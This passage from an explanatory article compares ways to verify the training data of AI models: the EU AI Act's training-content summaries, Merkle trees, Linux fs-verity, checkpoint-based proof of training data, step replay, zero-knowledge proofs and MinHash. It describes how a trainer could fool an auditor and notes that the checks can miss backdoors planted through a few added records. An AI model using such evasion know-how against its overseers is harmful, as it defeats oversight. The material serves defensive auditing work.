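Chantasantitam and colleagues cite TEE.fail as an example of the attacks they exclude. The exclusion is common in this field, but it is serious for an audit because a trainer who owns the machine has physical access to it. A signature made with a stolen attestation key looks just like a genuine one, so the auditor would have no reason to believe anything in the report, including the dataset digest, even if collisions in the hash are hard to find.

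A trainer who rents a machine in someone else's data centre normally can't open it up. The auditor then has to trust the company that runs the data centre instead.

### Is a legal declaration precise enough to hash?

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) specifies what providers of general-purpose models have to include in the summary that the EU AI Act requires. The requirements depend on the source of the data:

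| Source | What the provider has to disclose |
|---|---|
| Large public datasets | Name and link, or a description if there is no link |
| Smaller public datasets | A general description |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether there are any such licences, and the type of data, such as text or images |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
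| Websites the provider has scraped | A description and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
| Data from the provider's users | Which services it came from, and the type of data |
| Data generated by AI models | The type of data and the models that generated it |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type that the provider used. Small companies may list fewer domains.

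The template has no field for a hash. The European Commission deliberately leaves details of individual works and the exact mix of sources out of it, partly to protect trade secrets. The provider reports the total amount of text by ticking one of three boxes. The middle box covers one billion to ten trillion tokens, so two training sets could fall in the same box even if one were 10,000 times larger than the other.

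An auditor could compute a digest for some large public datasets by following the link and hashing the files, if the link leads to the version the trainer used. But if the trainer used only part of a dataset, the summary need only describe the general approach to selecting that part, which isn't enough to reconstruct the exact records.

For scraped websites, a list of domain names does even less to identify the exact bytes in the training data. Providers may volunteer the web addresses of individual works, but the content at an address can change, as Carlini and colleagues showed with expired domains.

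The summary therefore can't replace a reference digest. An auditor can use it to identify which datasets to ask about, but the trainer or a supplier would then have to provide the exact data or a digest that the auditor trusts.

The law also creates a chain of summaries. If a company modifies another company's model enough to become its legal provider, its summary needs to cover only the data used for the modification, but must name the original model and link to that model's summary if one is available. An auditor who follows these links may reach a model without a summary, since providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before August 2025.

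The EU's AI Office, which enforces these rules, can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly. It can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But under the European Commission's notice, it does not check whether a provider used a particular work for training, a question that a digest could help answer.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, and sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

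Few providers had published summaries before then. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for them in January 2026 and found four, plus a Microsoft document with a similar structure. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. One of the four summaries was for Bielik, a Polish model based on one from Mistral, a company for which they found no summary.

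Blankvoort and colleagues graded each document on how completely and clearly it followed the template and how useful it would be to people seeking to enforce their rights. The image generator Bria 3.2 received an A for usefulness. According to its summary, Bria's developers trained it only on licensed data, for which the template requires very little detail. So a provider can write a good summary by the law's standards without identifying any file that an auditor could hash.

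## How do other ways of checking training data compare?

An auditor can compare multiset digests only after a run has read every record exactly once. A Merkle tree keeps a separate hash for each record, so a program can check one record without reading the others.

### One record at a time

Suppose a dataset has four records, A to D, and h is an ordinary hash function such as SHA-256. Someone the auditor trusts builds the tree from the bottom up:

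1. Hash each record, which gives a, b, c and d.
2. Join neighbouring hashes and hash them again: p = h(a‖b) and q = h(c‖d).
3. Hash these two results together. This gives the root, r = h(p‖q).

The training program needs to store only r. When it reads the third record from an untrusted disk, the disk returns the record along with d and p. The program hashes the record to get c, computes h(c‖d) to get q, and checks whether h(p‖q) equals r. A false record passes only if someone has found a collision in h. The record's position determines the order in which the program joins the hashes, so the check also fails if the disk returns B as the third record.

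The proof for one record contains one hash per level of the tree, and doubling the dataset adds only one level, so the work per record is O(log n), where n is the number of records. For BookCorpus, the 27 hashes in a proof take up 864 bytes. The whole tree, with one hash at the bottom for each of the 74 million short records, would take up about 4.7 GB, almost as much as the dataset. But it can stay on the untrusted disk, because false hashes would fail the same check.

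The program can check each record before the model trains on it and stop at the first false one. Each check is independent of the others, so the method still works with extra epochs, early stops and restarts. However, independent checks can't show that the run was complete. A run that read only record 1, a million times, would pass every check, while a multiset digest would reveal both the repeats and the omissions.

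If two versions of a dataset have different Merkle roots, their trees also show where they differ. Comparing the hashes at each level and following the branch that doesn't match locates a single changed record among 74 million in 27 steps. This requires the original tree. In *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity*, Ali and Cassioli (2026) rebuild it from a second copy of the data, which they accept only if its root matches a published value. They consider a company that learns after training that a partner's dataset had changed. The company can use a correct copy to train its next model, but to assess the existing one, it needs to know whether someone flipped two labels or thousands.

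Ali and Cassioli hash every cell of a table separately and build a tree from the hashes. For a table with 50 rows and 30 columns, building the tree took 195 milliseconds, about 30 times as long as hashing whole rows, but it identified the exact cell that had changed instead of only the row. Their tests found every change, but the tree's design guarantees this, so the result mainly shows that the software works.

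### Letting the operating system check each page

Linux can do these checks itself. Its fs-verity feature protects single files, and dm-verity protects a whole disk or partition.

With fs-verity, the system usually splits a file into blocks of 4,096 bytes. One block holds 128 SHA-256 hashes, so each level of the hash tree is about 128 times smaller than the one below. The whole tree takes up about 1/127 of the file's size, which would be about 6.3 GB for the Pile's 800 GB. The system builds the tree once and makes the file read-only.

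According to the Linux kernel documentation, a program that reads a bad page gets an error or, if the file is memory-mapped, a signal that normally terminates the program. The system also checks pages when it reloads them, so there is no gap between checking a mapped record and using it.

Shuffled training reads data in random order, which is slower than reading a file from start to finish. In a sequential read, the system has usually already loaded and checked the hashes it needs. The documentation doesn't give timings.

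The feature enforces whatever digest the file has, so trusted code still has to compare that digest with a reference value. The digest combines the root with the file's length and other details, because a large file has the same root as a small file that consists of the large file's top block of hashes. It therefore differs from the file's SHA-256 hash, and a supplier would have to publish this particular digest. An outside auditor would also need attestation of the operating system that does the checking.

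The protection dm-verity gives also depends on its settings. The Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* page describes an option that checks each data block only the first time the system reads it. This saves work but misses changes made while the disk is in use, which reopens the check-to-use gap. Another option logs blocks that fail the check but still lets the program read them.

### Traces of the data in the model

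All these hashes cover only what a trustworthy program reads. Choi and colleagues look for evidence in the model's own history. The auditor doesn't need special hardware, but the trainer has to hand over the data, the code and a series of checkpoints. The protocol, which they call proof of training data, works roughly like this:

1. The random seed that the trainer derives from the data fixes the model's starting weights as well as the order of the records.
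2. The trainer saves a checkpoint after each segment of the run.
3. The auditor recomputes the seed and checks the starting weights against it.
4. For each segment, the auditor takes a small sample of the declared records and tests whether the next checkpoint shows signs of having just learned them.
5. The auditor retrains suspicious segments and compares the results with the reported checkpoints, allowing for small differences between machines.

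Step 4 uses the fact that models briefly overfit to what they have just seen. The loss measures how badly a model predicts a piece of text. For a record d and a checkpoint W, the memorization score is

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen records − loss on d

If the average loss on unseen text is 3.2 and the loss on d is 2.9, the score is 0.3. The average score for a segment should peak at the checkpoint immediately after it, then fade. If the peak is missing, the trainer may have invented the checkpoint.

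Choi and colleagues tested this on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, using 1% of the records. The test could distinguish an honestly reported segment from one in which the trainer had secretly skipped 5% of the data. It also detected a history pasted together from two runs, because the later checkpoints showed no memorization of the earlier segments. These tests used 1.3% as much computation as the training itself, not counting any retraining.

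Secretly added data is much harder to find. The memorization test missed the addition even when a segment had 50% more data than declared, because the auditor can't test records they don't know about. The extra data did move the weights further than expected, as did adding just 5% from a different source (computer code). But Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the tests can miss backdoors planted through a few extra records or small edits to the weights. They call the tests an opening proposal and don't claim the tests are provably secure.

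Without the checkpoints, the evidence is weaker still. Membership inference tries to tell from a finished model whether a given record was in its training data. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that a positive result isn't sound proof, because nobody can measure how often the test gives a false alarm. Measuring that would require training comparable models without the record, which is too expensive for large models. They think better evidence is possible if the data's owner planted special test records or watermarks in advance, or can extract the data from the model.

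### Replaying steps exactly

Later projects rely more on replay, and several of them remove the small differences between machines that Choi and colleagues had to allow for. These differences arise because computers round after each addition. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding 0.4 + 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. GPUs add thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that varies with the hardware. (The sums in a multiset hash don't have this problem, because modular arithmetic on integers is exact.)

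In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) fix the order of every sum, which slows computation somewhat, and define the sequence of training data so that it doesn't depend on the number of GPUs. Anyone can then replay a training step of their 1.6-billion-parameter model on an ordinary processor or graphics card and get exactly the same bits. Replaying the whole run on one such machine isn't feasible, so the researchers ask many volunteers to check different steps. Volunteers can do this because the researchers published the entire dataset, which a trainer with confidential data can't do.

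If the auditor replays only a sample, the chance of catching a false step depends on how many there are. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, give the probability for an auditor who replays s of N steps when k of them are false:

P = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

Here C(N, s) is the number of ways to choose s steps from N. If the auditor checks 10 steps in a run of 200, the chance of catching at least one false step is 5% if there is one, 23% if there are five and 41% if there are ten. The trainer has to commit to all the records before the auditor draws the sample. Otherwise, the trainer could falsify only steps that won't be checked.

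In Xia and colleagues' system, a client hires a company to fine-tune a model and then replays some of the training steps. The replays matched bit for bit over 2,100 steps, on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They also tried to find suspicious steps by looking for unusual changes in the loss or the weights. This cut audit time by 49% and 67% for two kinds of false learning rate. Skipped updates mostly looked normal, and when none of them stood out, the audit took 38% longer than with a purely random sample.

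The design includes a Merkle root of the declared dataset. The prototype checks only the hashes and positions of the batches, so it can show that a step used the recorded batch, but not that the batch came from the declared dataset.

Liu and Sharma's *Training Witnesses* replays steps on the trainer's machine during training, and the auditor checks the resulting certificate. With 1% of updates replayed, the method almost always detected data that had been added, removed or substituted at rates earlier studies had found effective for poisoning. It detected added data much better than the method by Choi and colleagues. Training a two-billion-parameter model took up to 19% longer. The practical version depends on a deliberately obscured program, and Liu and Sharma call it an engineering assumption that the trainer can't alter or imitate this program. That assumption is a weaker basis than a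 key inside a chip.

### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a statement is true without learning anything else. The trainer publishes commitments, which are short values that fix the dataset and the finished weights without disclosing them. The trainer then proves that the declared training procedure, applied to the committed data, produces the committed weights. The auditor doesn't have to trust the trainer or a chip manufacturer, but still needs to know that the data commitment belongs to the declared dataset, as with a reference digest.

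Auditors can also use the commitments later. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which auditors can request the result of a calculation on the hidden data, with a proof that the result is correct.

These proofs are slow to generate. Kaizen, a 2024 system, needed about 15 minutes to prove one training iteration of VGG-11, a small image classifier. Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2 for 18,000 iterations, which would take more than six months to prove at that rate.

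Proofs have become faster since then, mostly for narrower tasks. VeriLoRA proves one step of LoRA fine-tuning, which trains only a small set of extra weights, in about 250 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, so a 200-step run would take about 14 hours. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) still consider it impractical to prove every step of training a large language model. Their system instead proves how well a finished model performs on texts that the auditor chooses after the trainer has committed to the weights. The main calculations take 41 to 59 seconds to prove for models with just over a billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. But the proof doesn't cover the training data, so it can't show whether the trainer used the declared dataset.

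A proposal from June 2026 is more ambitious. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, describe a design for pre-training the largest models:

1. Before training, the trainer publishes a hash that covers the model's architecture and the Merkle roots of the dataset and starting weights.
2. During training, the trainer's GPUs hash selected intermediate results, and the trainer publishes these hashes.
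3. Devices on the network cables, installed by the auditor, hash the traffic between machines. Without them, the trainer could publish consistent hashes for a calculation that never took place.
4. The auditor picks steps at random. The trainer reruns each one and proves that the committed data and procedure lead to the published hashes.

This system would check the rounding that the GPU performed, whereas most earlier systems prove a version of the calculation with simplified numbers. The trainer would have to make training exactly repeatable, which accounts for most of the estimated overhead of 2–10%. On a $100 million run, the overhead would be $2 million to $10 million, not counting the cost of generating the proofs.

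These estimates are for a system that doesn't exist yet. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a working version to take about 36 months and list thirteen open problems. The first design leaves out reinforcement learning and mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of their weights for each token), though many of the most capable models depend on both.

### How similar are two datasets?

A digest can show that the original Alpaca dataset differs from the corrected version, but not whether they share 10% of their records or 99%. *Datasig* (2025), a tool from the security company Trail of Bits, estimates this overlap with a method called MinHash.

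The program applies 400 different hash functions to the dataset and keeps only the smallest value each function produces. These 400 values are the dataset's fingerprint. To compare two datasets, the program counts how many of their fingerprint values match.

This works because the smallest value in the two datasets combined is equally likely to come from any of the distinct records. If that record is in both datasets, the two minimums match, and otherwise they almost certainly differ. The chance of a match is the number of shared records divided by the number of distinct records across both datasets. For {A, B, C} and {A, B, D}, it is 2/4, so about 200 of the 400 values should match.

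Trail of Bits gives the margin of error as about 5%. In a test with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the tool estimated that the full training set and half of it were 52.5% similar, when the true figure is 50%.

Different datasets can have the same MinHash fingerprint. If someone adds 250 records to a dataset of ten million, the fingerprint has about a 99% chance of staying the same, because a new record changes it only by producing a new minimum for one of the 400 functions. MinHash also ignores how many copies of a record the dataset contains, and its fingerprint isn't tied to any training run.

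The table compares these methods with the multiset hash. A partial read here means that a run skips records, repeats them or stops early.

| Method | What a successful check shows | Reported or estimated cost | What the auditor must trust | Partial reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiset hash in *PAL\*M* | The program read every declared record exactly once | 5.9% more time for GPT-2 training with mapped data | Attested code, Intel and NVIDIA hardware | No |
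| Merkle tree | Each record the program read was the declared one for that position | About log₂ n hashes per record | The code that checks the records | Yes |
| fs-verity and dm-verity | Each page the system loaded matched a known digest | About 0.8% more storage with fs-verity, slower random reads | The operating system and its settings | Yes |
| Proof of training data | The checkpoints are consistent with the declared data, apart from small additions | 1.3% of the training computation, plus retraining | No special hardware, but the auditor must see the data, code and weights | Yes, if declared |
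| Exact replay | The replayed steps match the trainer's records | Up to 19% more training time for Liu and Sharma | The auditor's own replay, or Liu and Sharma's obscured program | Yes |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | The proved steps followed the declared procedure on the committed data | About 250 seconds per LoRA step at 13 billion parameters; 2–10% estimated for the pre-training proposal, plus the proofs | The cryptography and, in the pre-training proposal, the network devices | Yes |
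| MinHash | Roughly what share of their records two datasets have in common | 400 hash functions per dataset | Whoever computes the fingerprints | Doesn't examine training runs |
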